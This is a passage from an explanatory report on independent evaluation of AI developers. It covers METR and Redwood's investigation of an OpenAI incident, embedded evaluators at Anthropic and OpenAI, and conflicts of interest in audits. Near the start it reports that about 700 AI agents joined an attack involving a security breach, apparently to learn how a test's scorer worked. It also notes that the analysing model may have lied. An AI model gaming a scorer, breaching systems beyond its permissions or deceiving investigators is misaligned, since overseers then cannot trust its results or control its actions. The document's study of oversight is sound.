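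Wijk and colleagues also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, and they had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice the model lying but said they couldn't rule it out.

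The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. None of the questions asked whether anyone at OpenAI had recorded, estimated or accepted the risk beforehand, so the investigation established very little about the decision to run the agents.

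OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. The report says OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood had not seen the report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-November, Anthropic had largely kept this promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had announced a narrower arrangement.

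Six METR staff have had offices, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic since at least 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

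OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four evaluators. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

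The terms for METR at Anthropic come from Reuters and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Those for Apollo come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes Apollo's announcement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
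| Talking to staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, with a few exceptions | OpenAI selects the staff |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require narrow redactions that METR may publicly criticise | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

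Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees. These limits would seriously hamper an audit of risk acceptance, because the form on file gives the official reasons for a launch, while the doubts are more likely to be in messages, as they were at Macondo. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Evaluators can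 also ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

Employees also have to feel safe talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear would make interviews less useful.

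OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. They may show whether a safeguard works, but they aren't designed to show whether the right person accepted the remaining risk for good reasons. METR's terms at Anthropic allow it to publish on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and that scope seems broad enough to include an acceptance decision.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who publishes

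METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The credits are unlikely to have made METR much more favorable to OpenAI, since they were worth less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR reported raising in six months.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, but the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accountants have the same conflict of interest when they sell consulting to a company they audit.

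An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. Wijk and colleagues say that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies. While drafting and negotiating redactions, they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. Their disclosure is unusually honest, and the same pressure probably applies to any reviewer who needs to be invited back.

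The developer usually chooses the evaluator as well. This can undermine an audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose 70% of competent auditors would call a certain acceptance unreasonable. A developer that can privately try three of them, and publish only a favourable opinion, will get one with probability

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms that prevent this kind of shopping. They also call for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

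Infobae reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank examiner works for the regulator and the bank can't remove them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted OpenAI to give investigators the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, or the law to require this after sufficiently severe incidents.

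The right to publish matters most when the findings are bad. If an evaluator can't publish everything, its most valuable right is probably to say what the company removed and how much the removals affected the conclusions. METR had that right in its November assessment. Without it, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

### Secrecy and access

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. An evaluator with access to unreleased models gives thieves and spies another target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A detailed report on how to get past a safeguard can also help attackers.

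But evaluators often need the same information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which makes their conclusions less reliable. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so a developer could give an evaluator a week with a finished model and call that appropriate.

To ease the conflict, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public could then read a redacted version of the audit, while the board and sometimes a regulator received the full version. If an acceptance were disputed, directors could compare the auditor's objections with the chief executive's reasons for accepting the risk.

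An auditor can do much of a register audit without learning dangerous secrets, such as how the company trains its models. The auditor can check whether a risk owner knows their duties, whether someone signed the acceptance before a launch, and whether anyone changed a threshold in the week before it. They could publish the results as counts, for example that five of 40 entries had no dated acceptance. Developers have a strong case for hiding the methods that make their models improve so fast, but a much weaker one for hiding whether anyone signed a risk acceptance.

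Without confidential information, it is harder to judge whether a risk acceptance was reasonable, because the auditor needs the evidence behind the risk estimate. The public can't see all of that evidence, so it has to rely on auditors who can, and it has more reason to trust auditors the developer didn't choose.
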